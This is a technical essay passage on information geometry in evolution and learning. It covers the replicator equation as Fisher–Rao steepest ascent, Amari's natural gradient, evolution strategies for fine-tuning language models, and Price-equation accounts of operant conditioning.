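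Concentrating on the best hypothesis can even make predictions worse. When the two coins were equally probable at the start, the average prediction was (0.2 + 0.6)/2 = 0.4, which was correct. Shalizi notes that the squared error of an average prediction equals the average squared error of the separate predictions minus the variance of those predictions. Here each coin's squared error is 0.04 and the variance is also 0.04, so the average prediction has zero error. As updating removes the weaker hypothesis, the prediction moves toward 0.6 and the squared error rises to 0.04. Similarly, in a desert where 40% of years are wet, the second type of plant would eventually take over, although an even mix of the two types would have matched the climate.

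## Choosing how to measure distance between populations

KL divergence and the variance in relative fitness both measure how far selection has moved a population. The choice of distance measure also determines which direction is steepest. On a hillside, the steepest direction gains the most height for a step of a given length, and hikers agree on it because they all measure steps in metres. There is no agreed unit for the distance between populations, so "steepest ascent" is undefined until we choose how to measure the length of a step.

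Suppose three types have shares of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 and fitnesses of 0, 1 and 2, where fitness now means a growth rate in continuous time. The ordinary length of a change in shares is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The Fisher–Rao metric divides each squared change by the type's share before adding. The table compares two ways of changing the shares and gives the rise in average fitness from a step of length 0.1.

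| Changes in share, in proportion | Rise for an ordinary length of 0.1 | Rise for a Fisher–Rao length of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| −1, 0, 1 | 0.141 | 0.058 |
| −0.30, 0.16, 0.14 | 0.120 | 0.066 |

If we measure distance by ordinary length, the steepest direction takes share from the least fit type and gives all of it to the fittest. Selection instead follows the steepest direction by Fisher–Rao length, in which most of the gain goes to the middle type because the fittest type is still rare and has few members to reproduce.

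### Deriving the replicator equation

Let rᵢ be the growth rate of type i, r̄ the average growth rate, and vᵢ the speed at which the type's share changes. If the growth rates are constant, average fitness rises at the rate Σ rᵢvᵢ. Mertikopoulos and Sandholm (2016), in *Riemannian game dynamics*, call this sum the gain from motion and subtract a cost of motion from it. With half the squared Fisher–Rao length as the cost, the quantity to maximize is

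Σ rᵢvᵢ − ½ Σ vᵢ²/qᵢ

The speeds must add up to zero, because the shares always add up to 1. Raising vᵢ slightly changes the total at the rate rᵢ − vᵢ/qᵢ. At the maximum this rate is the same for every type, since otherwise we could increase the total by taking a little speed from one type and giving it to another. If the common value is λ, then vᵢ = qᵢ(rᵢ − λ), and these speeds add up to zero only if λ = r̄. Hence

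dqᵢ/dt = qᵢ(rᵢ − r̄)

This is the replicator equation. In the example with three types, r̄ is 0.6 and the speeds are −0.30, 0.16 and 0.14. Measuring distance by ordinary length instead would remove the factor qᵢ and replace r̄ with the unweighted average of the growth rates, which is 1, so the speeds would be −1, 0 and 1. Mertikopoulos and Sandholm treat the replicator equation and this alternative, called the projection dynamics, as the two basic members of a large family, which has one member for each way of measuring distance.

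In 1958, the geneticist Motoo Kimura showed that selection raises average fitness as fast as possible under a certain constraint on the changes in share. In 1979, the mathematicians Siavash Shahshahani and Ethan Akin turned that constraint into a measure of distance. *Information Geometry and Evolutionary Game Theory* (Harper, 2009) shows that this measure is the Fisher information metric that statisticians use for probability distributions. It also gives the matching form of Fisher's theorem, in which average fitness rises at a rate equal to the variance in fitness. In the example, that rate is 0.44.

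### Two types on a circle

In the running example, the two types leave one and three offspring, which correspond to growth rates of ln 1 = 0 and ln 3 = 1.099 per generation. If p is the second type's share, average fitness is p ln 3, and its ordinary slope is ln 3 at every p. With only two types there is only one way up, so the metric affects the speed but not the direction. The Fisher–Rao metric multiplies the slope by p(1 − p):

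dp/dt = p(1 − p) ln 3

The speed is 0.275 at p = 0.5 and 0.099 at p = 0.9. Under this equation, the odds of the second type triple in each unit of time, so p goes from 0.5 to 0.75 in one unit, as it did in a single discrete generation. If p rose at the ordinary slope instead, it would reach 1 after 0.46 units, and the first type would be extinct even though its members replace themselves exactly.

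Under the replicator equation, a type that is present can become very rare but never disappears in a finite time, as long as the growth rates are bounded. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) proves this by showing that the logarithm of each share can change only at a limited speed. A type that is absent also cannot appear. Under the projection dynamics, types can disappear in a finite time and absent types can appear.

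Fisher–Rao distance can be shown on a graph with √(1 − p) on the horizontal axis and √p on the vertical axis. The squares of the two coordinates add up to 1, so every possible population lies on a quarter circle of radius 1. The population is at an angle of 45 degrees when p = 0.5 and 60 degrees when p = 0.75. Fisher–Rao distance is twice the length of the arc between these points. The arc has length 0.262, so the distance is 0.524 and its square is 0.274. This is close to the Jeffreys divergence of 0.275 and to the variance in relative fitness, 0.25, which Frank treats as a version of the squared distance for discrete steps. In the next generation, p is 0.9 and the angle is 71.6 degrees. Later generations approach 90 degrees without reaching it. With three types, the quarter circle becomes one eighth of the surface of a sphere.

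### Why divide by the share

One reason to use the Fisher–Rao metric is that irrelevant labels don't affect the distances it gives. Suppose someone paints half of the second type's members blue, which does not affect their growth, and then counts blue and unpainted members as separate types. Under the replicator equation, the second type's total share rises at 0.275 when p is 0.5, both before and after the painting. Under the projection dynamics, it would rise at 0.549 before the painting and 0.732 afterwards. Harper cites a theorem that the Fisher metric is the only one, up to a constant factor, that is invariant under sufficient statistics, which are summaries that leave out only uninformative detail such as the paint.

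Another reason to use Fisher–Rao distance is that it compares a change in shares with the change that chance alone would typically produce in a finite population. In the Wright–Fisher model with 100 members, random sampling typically shifts p by about 0.05 when p is 0.5 and by about 0.03 when p is 0.9. On the circle, both shifts are about 2.9 degrees. *Introductory Lectures on Stochastic Population Systems* (2017) notes that the Shahshahani gradient coincides with the gradient associated with the Wright–Fisher model and appears in the formula for how unlikely large random departures are.

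Frank derives the metric without using either argument. If relative fitness is the trait, the selection term in the Price equation is Σ (Δqᵢ)²/qᵢ, which is the discrete form of the squared length. He suggests that the Fisher metric may appear in so many fields because it follows from simple definitions.

However, "steepest ascent" means very little when derived this way. Because w is calculated from the outcome, any change in shares is in the steepest direction for the average of the w it defines. The statement is informative only if fitness is determined independently of the change, as when a biologist already knows the growth rates.

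### When there is no hill

With constant growth rates, average fitness rises along the whole path, as *On the Fisher Metric of Conditional Probability Polytopes* (2014) also notes. If growth rates depend on the shares, the fitness landscape may change as the population evolves. The replicator equation still describes steepest ascent if the growth rates are the slopes of some fixed function of the shares. The population then climbs that function, called a potential, which need not be average fitness.

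The selfish type from the earlier example always leaves two more offspring than the other type, but its spread reduces everyone's offspring. If we treat those offspring numbers as growth rates, the population climbs the potential 2p, where p is the selfish type's share of the population. Average fitness is 3 − 2p, so it falls as p rises.

*Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (Hofbauer and Sigmund, 2003) gives an exact test for whether a potential exists. For any three types arranged in a loop, the test adds up how strongly each type's growth rate depends on the share of the next. A potential exists exactly when this sum is the same in both directions around every such loop. With two types, a potential always exists. One also exists when types meet in pairs and both partners get the same payoff, and it then equals half the average payoff.

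Rock–paper–scissors fails the test. Suppose each win is worth 1 and each loss −1, so rock's payoff is the share of scissors minus the share of paper, and similarly for the other two. Adding the payoffs around the loop gives 3 in one direction and −3 in the other. The average payoff is always zero, since every win is someone else's loss.

If rock has a share of 0.5 and the others have 0.25 each, the payoffs are 0 for rock, 0.25 for paper and −0.25 for scissors. Paper's share grows at a rate of 0.0625, and scissors' share shrinks at the same rate. As paper becomes common, scissors starts to do well, and then rock does. Hofbauer and Sigmund report that the shares move around the equal mix in closed orbits. The variance in payoff at the starting point is 0.031. By Fisher's measure, selection is therefore raising the average payoff at that rate, while the changing mix of opponents lowers it at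 the same rate.

The shares can settle down without climbing a potential. If a win adds more to the payoff than a loss subtracts, the shares spiral in toward the equal mix, but the game still fails the test for having a potential. Mertikopoulos and Sandholm likewise claim steepest ascent only for games that have one.

### Two Fisher matrices

Shun-ichi Amari applied the same geometry to training. His *Neural Learning in Structured Parameter Spaces* (1996) defines steepest descent as the direction that lowers the loss most for a small step of fixed length. If a matrix G defines the length, that direction is −G⁻¹ times the ordinary gradient. Amari calls G⁻¹ times the gradient the natural gradient, and his better-known account of it is *Natural Gradient Works Efficiently in Learning* (1998). Harper notes that the replicator equation is also called the natural gradient in information geometry.

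For G, Amari normally uses the Fisher information matrix. With one parameter θ and a probability distribution P that depends on it, the matrix is a single number, the average of the squared slope of ln P:

G = E[(d ln P/dθ)²]

G is large when a small change in θ makes a large difference to the distribution P. G therefore depends on what P is a distribution of, and there are two common choices.

Suppose a model has one weight, θ, and predicts an output of θx for an input x, with random noise of variance 1. The average of x² is 4. Amari takes P to be the distribution of inputs and outputs for the model at its current weight alone, which gives G = 4.

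Suppose instead that we have a population of such models, whose weights form a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1. If P is the distribution of weights and the parameter is their mean, then G is 1 divided by the variance, or 100.

| | Distribution over outputs | Distribution over weights |
|---|---|---|
| What varies | Inputs and outputs at one weight | Weights across the population |
| Fisher information | 4 | 100 |
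| Factor that multiplies the slope | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| What makes the information larger | A weight with more effect on outputs | Less variation among weights |

For the population, the slope is multiplied by the variance, as in the selection term of the Price equation. The output matrix has no such connection to that equation. Calling both results "the natural gradient" can make an ordinary training method look more like selection than it is.

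The two numbers are related when the spread of weights represents a statistician's uncertainty. Amari uses the standard result that with T examples, the best possible estimate of the weight has a variance of about G⁻¹/T, where G is the output matrix. With 25 examples this is 0.25/25 = 0.01, the variance of the population above, so the population's Fisher information is 25 times the output's. The spread in a biological population depends on mutation, migration and past selection, so there is no reason to expect such a match.

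Amari proves that his choice of metric helps when a network learns from examples one at a time and cannot revisit them. Ordinary gradient descent then generally learns less from each example than the best method that can store them all. The natural gradient, with a step size of 1/t for the example at time t, eventually becomes as accurate as that method. The proof assumes that the right weights stay the same, because ever-smaller steps cannot track weights that keep changing. Amari also uses the term "natural gradient" when G is not a Fisher matrix. To separate mixed signals, he chooses a metric that keeps distances the same when a fixed matrix multiplies all the candidate solutions.

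### Frank's Boltzmann weights

Frank describes Amari's natural gradient as a hybrid that combines the slope at a single point with the Fisher metric of a distribution over alternative parameter vectors. That description fits the population matrix but not Amari's matrix for neural networks, which concerns the network's outputs. Frank draws a different distinction between two meanings of the Fisher matrix: the Shahshahani metric, which has an entry of 1/share for each type, and the smaller matrix of classical estimation theory.

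A single network has no population of alternatives, so Frank has to supply one. He acknowledges that this takes "an arbitrary assumption". His choice is to weight every possible parameter setting by how well it performs, using Boltzmann weights, a formula from physics:

q(θ) ∝ exp(bU(θ))

Here U is performance and b determines how sharply the weights favor good settings. With b = 1, the Fisher matrix is the negative of the average curvature of performance over all settings. The step is then shorter in directions where performance curves more sharply.

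The earlier example with the loss (1 − θ)² shows how b affects the size of the step. At θ = 0.5, the slope of performance is 1. With b = 1, the weights form a bell curve around θ = 1 with a variance of 0.5, so θ moves by 0.5 and reaches its best value in one step. With b = 2, the variance and the step are both 0.25, and θ moves to 0.75. The second result matches the running example, but only because b now takes the place of the engineer's step size.

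In that example the curvature is the same everywhere. In a harder case, a model predicts θ² when the right answer is 1, again with noise of variance 1, and θ is 0.4. U is the log-likelihood, −½(1 − θ²)², and its slope is 0.672. Amari's G is 0.64, which gives a full step of 1.05. That step takes θ well past the best value of 1, so an engineer would have to shorten it. With b = 1, Frank's G is about 3.36, and θ moves to 0.6. The curvature at 0.4 itself has the wrong sign to serve as a metric. Averaging the curvature removes this problem, which is one of the advantages Frank lists.

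The average uses the performance of every possible setting, including many that the network will never have. Nobody can calculate this for a network with billions of parameters, whereas Amari's matrix needs only the current network and can be estimated from examples. Frank argues that the average typically gives a better direction toward the overall optimum, but he accepts that local estimates of curvature are sometimes better and often require less computation.

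He also considers the Fisher metric's independence from the choice of coordinates an advantage. Amari's matrix has this property because rewriting the parameters leaves the outputs unchanged. Boltzmann weights generally lack it, for the same reason that a flat prior over the side of a square is not flat over its area. Two engineers who parameterize the same network differently can therefore assign different weights to the same settings and take different steps.

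### Choosing the metric afterwards

So far, the metric has come from the shares, the outputs or a stated assumption. One can also start with an update and find a metric under which it is the direction of steepest improvement. *Is All Learning (Natural) Gradient Descent?* (Shoji, Suzuki and Kozachkov, 2024) shows that this is possible for a wide class of learning rules that improve performance.

For example, suppose that performance rises only with the first of two parameters, so its gradient is (1, 0), and that a rule moves the parameters in the direction (1, 2). Measured by ordinary distance, most of this movement is in the second parameter, which doesn't affect performance. But if the squared length of a step (a, b) is 5a² − 4ab + b², the step (1, 2) has length 1, while the step (1, 0) has length 2.24. Both steps raise performance by 1, to first order. The rule's direction therefore raises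 performance more per unit of length than the gradient's direction does, and no other direction raises it more.

The construction works whenever the update and the gradient point less than 90 degrees apart. Shoji and colleagues extend it to rules that sometimes make performance worse, as long as performance improves over a longer period, by using its average over that period. For discrete updates, the ordinary gradient is enough only if the steps are small and the loss is smooth.

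They also suggest a way to measure how much distortion the rewriting needs. Among all metrics that work, they choose the one whose squared lengths vary least between directions, then divide its largest squared length by its smallest. This ratio is 1 if the update already follows the ordinary gradient, and it grows without limit as the angle between the update and the gradient approaches 90 degrees. For the update (1, 2), it is about 18.

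## Estimating a gradient from a population of trials

The natural gradient rescales a slope that has already been calculated. When the slope can't be calculated, we can estimate it from a population, because fitter members tend to lie on the uphill side. Animal breeders have used this idea since the 1960s, and some methods for training neural networks use it too.

### Robertson's theorem

In papers of 1966 and 1968, the geneticist Alan Robertson gave a rule for how a trait responds to selection. An individual's breeding value, A, is the part of its trait value that we get by adding up the average effects of its genes. Robertson's rule, which geneticists call the secondary theorem of natural selection, is

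Δz̄ = Cov(w, A)

The right-hand side is the additive genetic covariance between the trait and relative fitness. In the earlier breeder's equation example, fitness has a covariance of 0.25 with the trait but 0.10 with the breeding value, and the response was 0.10. If the trait is fitness itself, the covariance is the additive genetic variance in fitness, as in Fisher's theorem. Robertson's theorem covers only selection, so mutation or a change in the genes' average effects would alter the response.

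Frank notes that much of the theory of quantitative genetics derives from Robertson's covariance. It is useful partly because a breeder can estimate it from records of traits, relatives and offspring, without knowing how the trait affects fitness. Similarly, an evolution strategy perturbs a program's parameters at random, scores the variants and moves toward the better ones.

### From a covariance to a slope

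Suppose the values of a parameter θ in a population follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and a member with value θ has fitness F(θ). As a function of μ, the average fitness F̄ is a smoothed version of F, because it averages F over values around μ. One round of selection moves the mean by Cov(w, θ), where w = F/F̄ is a member's relative fitness.

To find the slope of F̄, shift the whole bell curve slightly to the right. Its height at θ then changes at a proportional rate of (θ − μ)/σ², so members above the mean gain weight and those below lose it. Hence

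dF̄/dμ = E[F(θ)(θ − μ)]/σ² = Cov(F, θ)/σ²

Dividing by F̄ and multiplying by σ² gives

Cov(w, θ) = σ² × d ln F̄/dμ

For example, if F = exp(2θ) and σ = 0.1, then ln F̄ = 2μ + 0.02. Its slope is 2, so the mean moves by 0.01 × 2 = 0.02. In the previous section, using the Fisher matrix for a population of weights also multiplied the slope by the variance, so this step is the natural gradient of log smoothed fitness. Frank has to shrink the population to a point to get a gradient, but a normally distributed population gives one without shrinking if we accept the slope of the smoothed fitness instead of the slope at a point.

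Smoothing helps when F has jumps. Suppose that members with θ below 0 leave one offspring and members above 0 leave three. F is flat everywhere except at the jump, so its ordinary slope is zero or undefined. But if the bell curve is centered on 0, half the members have a relative fitness of 0.5 and half 1.5, as in the running example, and the mean moves up by 0.4σ. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) gives this as a reason to use evolution strategies on problems with no usable gradient, such as those where each answer is scored only as right or wrong.

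Bell curves are one case of a general identity. Let p be any distribution that depends on an adjustable number φ. When φ changes, the average score changes only because the probabilities do, at the rate Σ F × dp/dφ. Since dp/dφ is p times the slope of ln p, this sum is the average of F times the slope of ln p. That slope averages zero, because probabilities always add up to 1, so the average product is a covariance:

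dE(F)/dφ = Cov(F, d ln p/dφ)

In the running example, let φ be the second type's share, 0.5. The slopes of the two types' log shares with respect to φ are −2 and 2, and the types' fitnesses are 1 and 3. The covariance between slope and fitness is 2, which is the rate at which average fitness, 1 + 2φ, rises with φ. The policy gradient in reinforcement learning applies the same identity to the probabilities of actions.

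### The algorithm and its settings

The original evolution strategy, which Ingo Rechenberg described in 1965, compared one parent with one offspring and kept the better one. Later versions use every trial, including the bad ones. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) used the following simple version.

1. Start from the current parameters, θ.
2. Draw N random perturbations. Each perturbation ε has one entry per parameter, drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
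3. Score each of the N variants θ + σε.
4. Turn each score into a z-score, Z, by subtracting the average score and dividing by the standard deviation of the scores.
5. Average Z × ε over the trials, multiply by a step size α, and add the result to θ.
6. Discard the variants and repeat.

Suppose there are two parameters, the four perturbations are (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the first parameter affects the score twice as strongly as the second. The scores might be 3, 1, −1 and −3. The average of Z × ε is then (0.89, 0.45), which has the correct ratio of 2 to 1 and was found without calculating a slope.

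Step 5 can match the selection term of the Price equation exactly. If α is half of σ, as in the main experiments below, the step moves the parameters by Cov(w, θ) over the N trials, where w = 1 + Z/2 is a trial's relative fitness. A trial one standard deviation above average has a relative fitness of 1.5, and a trial one standard deviation below has 0.5. However, a trial more than two standard deviations below average has a negative relative fitness, which is impossible in a real population.

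The choice of σ determines how much detail the smoothing removes. Ripples in the score that repeat every 10σ keep 82% of their height after smoothing, whereas ripples that repeat every σ practically vanish. Fine ripples hide the overall slope when σ is too small, and curvature obscures it when σ is too large. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple model in which the best σ grows with the fourth root of the variance of the fine ripples, so multiplying the variance by sixteen doubles the best σ.

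Another choice is how to turn scores into weights. With scores of 1, 2, 3 and 100, the z-scores are −0.60, −0.58, −0.55 and 1.73, so the outlier largely determines the update. Using ranks instead would space the four trials evenly and make the update depend only on the order of the scores, so taking the logarithm of every score would not change it.

The perturbations can also be larger in some directions than in others. With several parameters, σ² becomes a covariance matrix, and the mean moves by that matrix times the slope of log smoothed fitness. CMA-ES, which Nikolaus Hansen and Andreas Ostermeier described in 2001, adapts the full matrix during the search, so the trials can spread farther along promising directions. Daan Wierstra and colleagues developed natural evolution strategies (2008, 2014), which use the natural gradient to update the distribution that produces the trials.

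A full covariance matrix for n parameters has n(n + 1)/2 separate entries, which is about 1.3 million for 1,600 parameters and more than 10¹⁹ for 7 billion. Qiu and colleagues therefore keep the matrix fixed, with the same σ for every parameter. Seung, Lee and Ko instead use a compressed matrix to adapt the perturbations to the curvature (*Low-Rank Curvature for Zeroth-Order Optimization in LLM Fine-tuning*).

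In 2017, Tim Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI also kept σ fixed when they trained deep networks to play games and control simulated bodies. Each perturbation came from a random seed, a number from which any computer can regenerate it, so the computers needed to exchange only seeds and scores. Later accounts differ on the population size. Qiu and colleagues say 10,000, while Sarkar and colleagues give a maximum of 1,440.

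### The cost of estimating a slope

If we had only the first and last of the four trials above, both parameters would get equal credit, because they always changed together. More trials reduce this kind of error, and for a linear score we can calculate how many we need.

Suppose there are n parameters. A cloud with the same σ in every direction looks the same however we turn the axes, so we can turn them until the gradient is 1 along the first axis and 0 along the others. A trial then changes the score by σε₁. Dividing this change by σ and multiplying by the perturbation gives one trial's estimate of the gradient:

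(ε₁², ε₁ε₂, …, ε₁εₙ)

Its average is (1, 0, …, 0), which is correct. The first entry has a variance of 2 and each of the other n − 1 entries has a variance of 1, so the expected squared error is n + 1. Averaging N independent trials divides it by N:

relative squared error = (n + 1)/N

With one parameter, 200 trials reduce the squared error to 1% of the squared gradient. With 7 billion parameters, the same accuracy would take 700 billion trials. With only 30 trials for those 7 billion parameters, the squared error is 233 million times the squared gradient, so the error is about 15,000 times as long as the gradient. If the score is linear, changing one parameter at a time gives every slope exactly from only n + 1 scores. Backpropagation computes the whole gradient with a small multiple of the computation needed for one score.

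This sounds fatal, but errors at right angles to the gradient do no harm if the score is linear, because they don't change it. They cost something only where the score curves. Suppose it curves downward equally in r directions, which include the gradient, and is flat in all the others. A step of η times the estimated gradient then gains η on average and loses ½hη²(1 + (r + 1)/N), where h is the curvature. With the best choice of η, the progress per step is

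1/(1 + (r + 1)/N)

of what the exact gradient would give. The total number of parameters has dropped out. With 30 trials, a model of 7 billion parameters would make one 233-millionth of the normal progress if all directions were curved, but half the normal progress if only 29 were.

### Language models with thirty trials

Until recently, evolution strategies optimized at most a few million parameters of a neural network. Qiu and colleagues used them to fine-tune all the parameters of language models with up to 8 billion parameters, using 30 trials per step. Fine-tuning continues the training of an already trained model on a particular task. In their main test, Countdown, the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, such as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50 = 950. They compared evolution strategies with PPO and GRPO, two standard reinforcement learning methods that use gradients. The table gives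 some of the accuracies in percent.

| Model | Before | PPO | GRPO, groups of 30 | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 10.0 | 20.1 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 52.8 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

All the methods scored the same number of training examples. The evolution strategy used the same settings for every model, while PPO and GRPO were tuned separately for each. The 2025 version of *Evolution Strategies at Scale* also reported that the evolution strategy usually needed less than 20% as many examples to reach the same accuracy. The 2026 conference abstract no longer lists this among the method's advantages.

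Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, found a much smaller lead over GRPO. They fine-tuned a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters on four tasks, again with 30 trials per step. On Countdown, accuracy rose from 20.5% to 75.1% after 100 steps and 78.6% after 300, compared with 74.5% for GRPO. On mathematics problems, it rose from 61.8% to 72.4% after 100 steps and 74.0% after 300, compared with 68.8% for GRPO. The models and settings differ from those of Qiu and colleagues, so the size of the advantage remains uncertain, but both groups found that 30 trials per step can be enough.

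A population of thirty may be close to the minimum for small models. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared populations of 8, 16, 32 and 64 on school mathematics problems. A model with 0.5 billion parameters got worse late in training with populations of 8 and 16, but kept improving with 32 and 64. For models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, populations of 16, 32 and 64 gave similar results.

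Training a language model from scratch seems to be different, because Sarkar and colleagues found that it needs large populations. They used up to 1,048,576 trials per step, which they made practical by building each perturbation of a matrix from two thin matrices. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, this can reduce the random numbers per trial from about 16.8 million to 8,192. The sum over many trials can still change the matrix in any direction.

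### Why so few trials are enough

Qiu and colleagues suggested that fine-tuning might involve far fewer directions than the model has parameters. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta had found in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) that adjusting a few combinations of parameters can work as well as adjusting all of them.

Liang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning*, propose that the score curves strongly in only a few directions, and that the number of these directions does not grow with the model. This corresponds to a small r in the formula above. To test this, they randomly perturbed Qwen models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and recorded the gain from the best of N perturbations. The gain leveled off at about 30 to 40 trials for every model size. The leveling off alone is weak evidence,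 because for most distributions the best of N draws rises more and more slowly as N grows. The similar number of trials across model sizes is stronger evidence. But they did not measure the curvature itself, and the best of N shows whether good variants exist, while the algorithm averages all the variants it draws.

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, also emphasize good variants. They found that the fraction of random perturbations that improve a trained model grows with the model's size. They then drew up to 5,000 perturbations at once, without repeated steps, and combined the answers of the best 50 by voting. This method mostly matched or beat PPO, GRPO and an evolution strategy for the same amount of training computation, though each answer requires running 50 models. Part of the gain came from better formatting of answers.

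Dailey and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on small Sudoku puzzles and on Countdown, with 30 trials per step. At first, many of the variants scored higher than the model they came from. Partway through training almost none did, yet the model kept improving, so good variants cannot fully explain the improvement.

With their settings of σ = 0.001 and α = 0.0005, every perturbation is about 83.7 long, give or take 0.0007, because the randomness in its billions of entries averages out. So if curvature is spread over many directions, it lowers every trial's score by about the same amount. Suppose the current model scores 100, curvature takes 5 points off each trial, and the slope typically adds or removes 1 point. The trials then all score around 95, worse than the current model. But subtracting their average removes the shared loss, so the z-scores still show which perturbations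 point uphill.

The step is about 7.6 long, because the random parts of the 30 perturbations mostly cancel. It is one eleventh as long as a trial, and the loss from curvature grows with the square of the length, so the step loses only 0.04 points to curvature. On average it gains 0.5 points from the slope, which brings the score to about 100.5.

The Price equation describes both the trials and the step, depending on the choice of z. If z is the parameter vector, the selection term is the step that improves the model. If z is the score, the selection term is 0.5, so reweighting the trials raises their average score from 95 to 95.5, which is still below the original model's score. The model with the averaged parameters scores far higher than the trials' average, and selection among copies could not have produced it without averaging their parameters.

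Dailey and colleagues tested this account in several ways. Perturbations that scored relatively well at a large σ also tended to do so at a small one, so their ranking contains information about the slope. Training with σ = 0.0001 or 0.00025 produced more variants that beat the current model but much less progress. Moving only toward the best of the 30 trials, by the same distance as a normal step, worked, but less well than the normal step. With a linear score, we would expect it to make about 37% of the normal progress, because the best of 30 trials is typically two standard deviations above average, while averaging 30 trials reduces the random part by a factor of √30, or about 5.5.

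The explanations are partly compatible, because Gan and Isola perturbed models before any fine-tuning, and Dailey and colleagues also found many good variants at that stage. The small number of strongly curved directions that Liang and colleagues propose would also limit how much random movement harms performance. The three papers are not fully independent of each other or of the original result, since Gan, Liang and Dailey all co-wrote the 2026 version of *Evolution Strategies at Scale*.

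### Where the random movement goes

In flat directions, nothing corrects the errors, so they accumulate as a random walk. Hoy and colleagues calculate that after T steps the squared distance from the starting point should be about α²Tn/N. For the model they trained, with α = 0.00075, T = 100 and n = 4 billion parameters, the predicted distance is 86.6, and the measured distance after training on Countdown was 87.3. GRPO reached about the same accuracy after moving only 1.0. When they treat the score as linear, the component along the gradient makes up less than one part in 100 million of each step's squared length, even without noise.

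Most of this movement seems harmless to the task, since Hoy and colleagues found no large drop in accuracy anywhere on the straight line between the two solutions. But it may harm other abilities. After they trained one model on all four tasks in turn, its accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had fallen from 77.5% to 73.8% with the evolution strategy and risen to 78.3% with GRPO. On a test of following instructions, however, its score rose 2.2 points with the evolution strategy and fell 1.3 with GRPO.

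The random walk can eventually hurt the trained task too. In runs by Liang and colleagues, the training score often rose, peaked and then declined. They attribute this to fast gains in the few strongly curved directions, followed by slow losses as errors build up in the many slightly curved ones. GRPO showed a similar pattern. Liang and colleagues suggest stopping near the peak or reducing the noise over time, for example by using more trials per step late in training.

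## Writing reinforcement learning as selection of behaviour

An evolution strategy varies a network's parameters and compares the resulting networks. Most reinforcement learning instead varies the actions a single network takes, then makes the more rewarding actions more probable. Psychologists described animal learning in much the same way long before anyone trained a network, and some called it a form of selection.

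### Selection by consequences

In the 1890s, Edward Thorndike shut hungry cats in boxes that they could open by pulling a loop or pressing a lever. The cats got out by trial and error, and took less time on later attempts. According to his law of effect, a response with satisfying results becomes more likely when the same situation recurs. B. F. Skinner built his account of operant conditioning on this law. In his account, consequences such as food reinforce the behaviour that produces them.

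In *Selection by consequences*, first published in 1981, Skinner (1984) grouped operant conditioning with natural selection and the evolution of cultures as processes in which past consequences determine what persists. He thought that an animal's inherited behaviour works well only under conditions like those in which it evolved, and that conditioning lets the animal acquire behaviour for new conditions. He limited selection by consequences to living things and "machines made by living things", which would exclude Price's crystals.

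Skinner gave no equation, but in 2017 William Baum applied the Price equation to behaviour, treating behaviours as the members of the population. *Reconceptualizing the Interaction of Behavior and Environment* illustrates this approach with a pigeon whose pecks at a key bring food, so that pecking becomes more frequent relative to the pigeon's other behaviours. Borgstede (2024), in *Behavioral selection in structured populations*, objects that Baum does not fully explain how earlier behaviours produce later ones, which makes it hard to say what the fitness of a behaviour is, since behaviours do not reproduce or die as individuals do.

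### A covariance-based law of effect

In *The formal foundation of an evolutionary theory of reinforcement*, Borgstede and Eggert (2021) therefore keep individuals as the members of the population. An animal that survives counts as its own offspring, so over a short period its fitness is its probability of survival. Any change in its behaviour belongs to the population's transmission term. They then apply the Price equation again within each animal, as Price did within groups. The members at this lower level are recurring episodes in the animal's life, such as its visits to the same feeder.

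The difficulty is that fitness belongs to the whole animal and does not vary between episodes, so its covariance with behaviour within one animal is zero. Borgstede and Eggert replace fitness with a prediction based on events such as finding food. Let b be the amount of a behaviour in an episode and p the amount of food obtained. Let s be the slope of fitness against food across the population, and δ all other change. Then, for an animal with fitness w,

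wΔb̄ = s Cov(p, b) + δ

This is the covariance-based law of effect. Suppose a bird spends 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of its time at a feeder in four episodes and gets 1, 2, 3 and 4 grams of food. The covariance between time at the feeder and food is 0.25. If w is 1 and each gram adds 0.1 to fitness, selection raises the bird's average time at the feeder by 0.025, from 50% to 52.5%. A bird that always spent half its time there would show no selection, because its behaviour would not vary.

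Borgstede concludes that learning tends to maximize fitness, which many ecologists assume when they apply evolutionary models to animals that learn. The conclusion holds only if food predicts fitness in the animal's current environment. Where sugar is unlimited, a preference for it could lower an animal's fitness even though the same preference helped its ancestors.

The selection term here also differs from the one in earlier sections because predicted fitness, unlike the relative fitness used there, does not measure how shares actually changed. If the bird ignored the food and kept spending half its time at the feeder, the selection term would still be 0.025, and δ would be −0.025.

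### Testing the law with models

The law therefore cannot fail, as Borgstede and Anselme (2024) acknowledge in *Model-based estimates for operant selection*. They compare it to Newton's second law, which can't be used to predict anything about a physical system until someone specifies the forces. They use the law to define selection, then estimate how much selection occurred in an experiment with pigeons.

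Their method estimates how the animal would have behaved if its food intake had stayed the same. Suppose a pigeon makes 30 pecks a minute on the first day of training and gets 3 items of food, and on the last day it makes 50 pecks a minute and gets 5 items. Under the last day's conditions, 30 pecks would have brought 3 items, so the method attributes the other 20 pecks to selection. Borgstede and Anselme apply this to where pigeons search, how fast they peck and how often they succeed, and check whether each estimate differs reliably from zero. A significant estimate doesn't show that the food caused the change, because if the pigeon had pecked faster only because it was hungrier, its food intake would have risen just as much and the estimate would still be 20.

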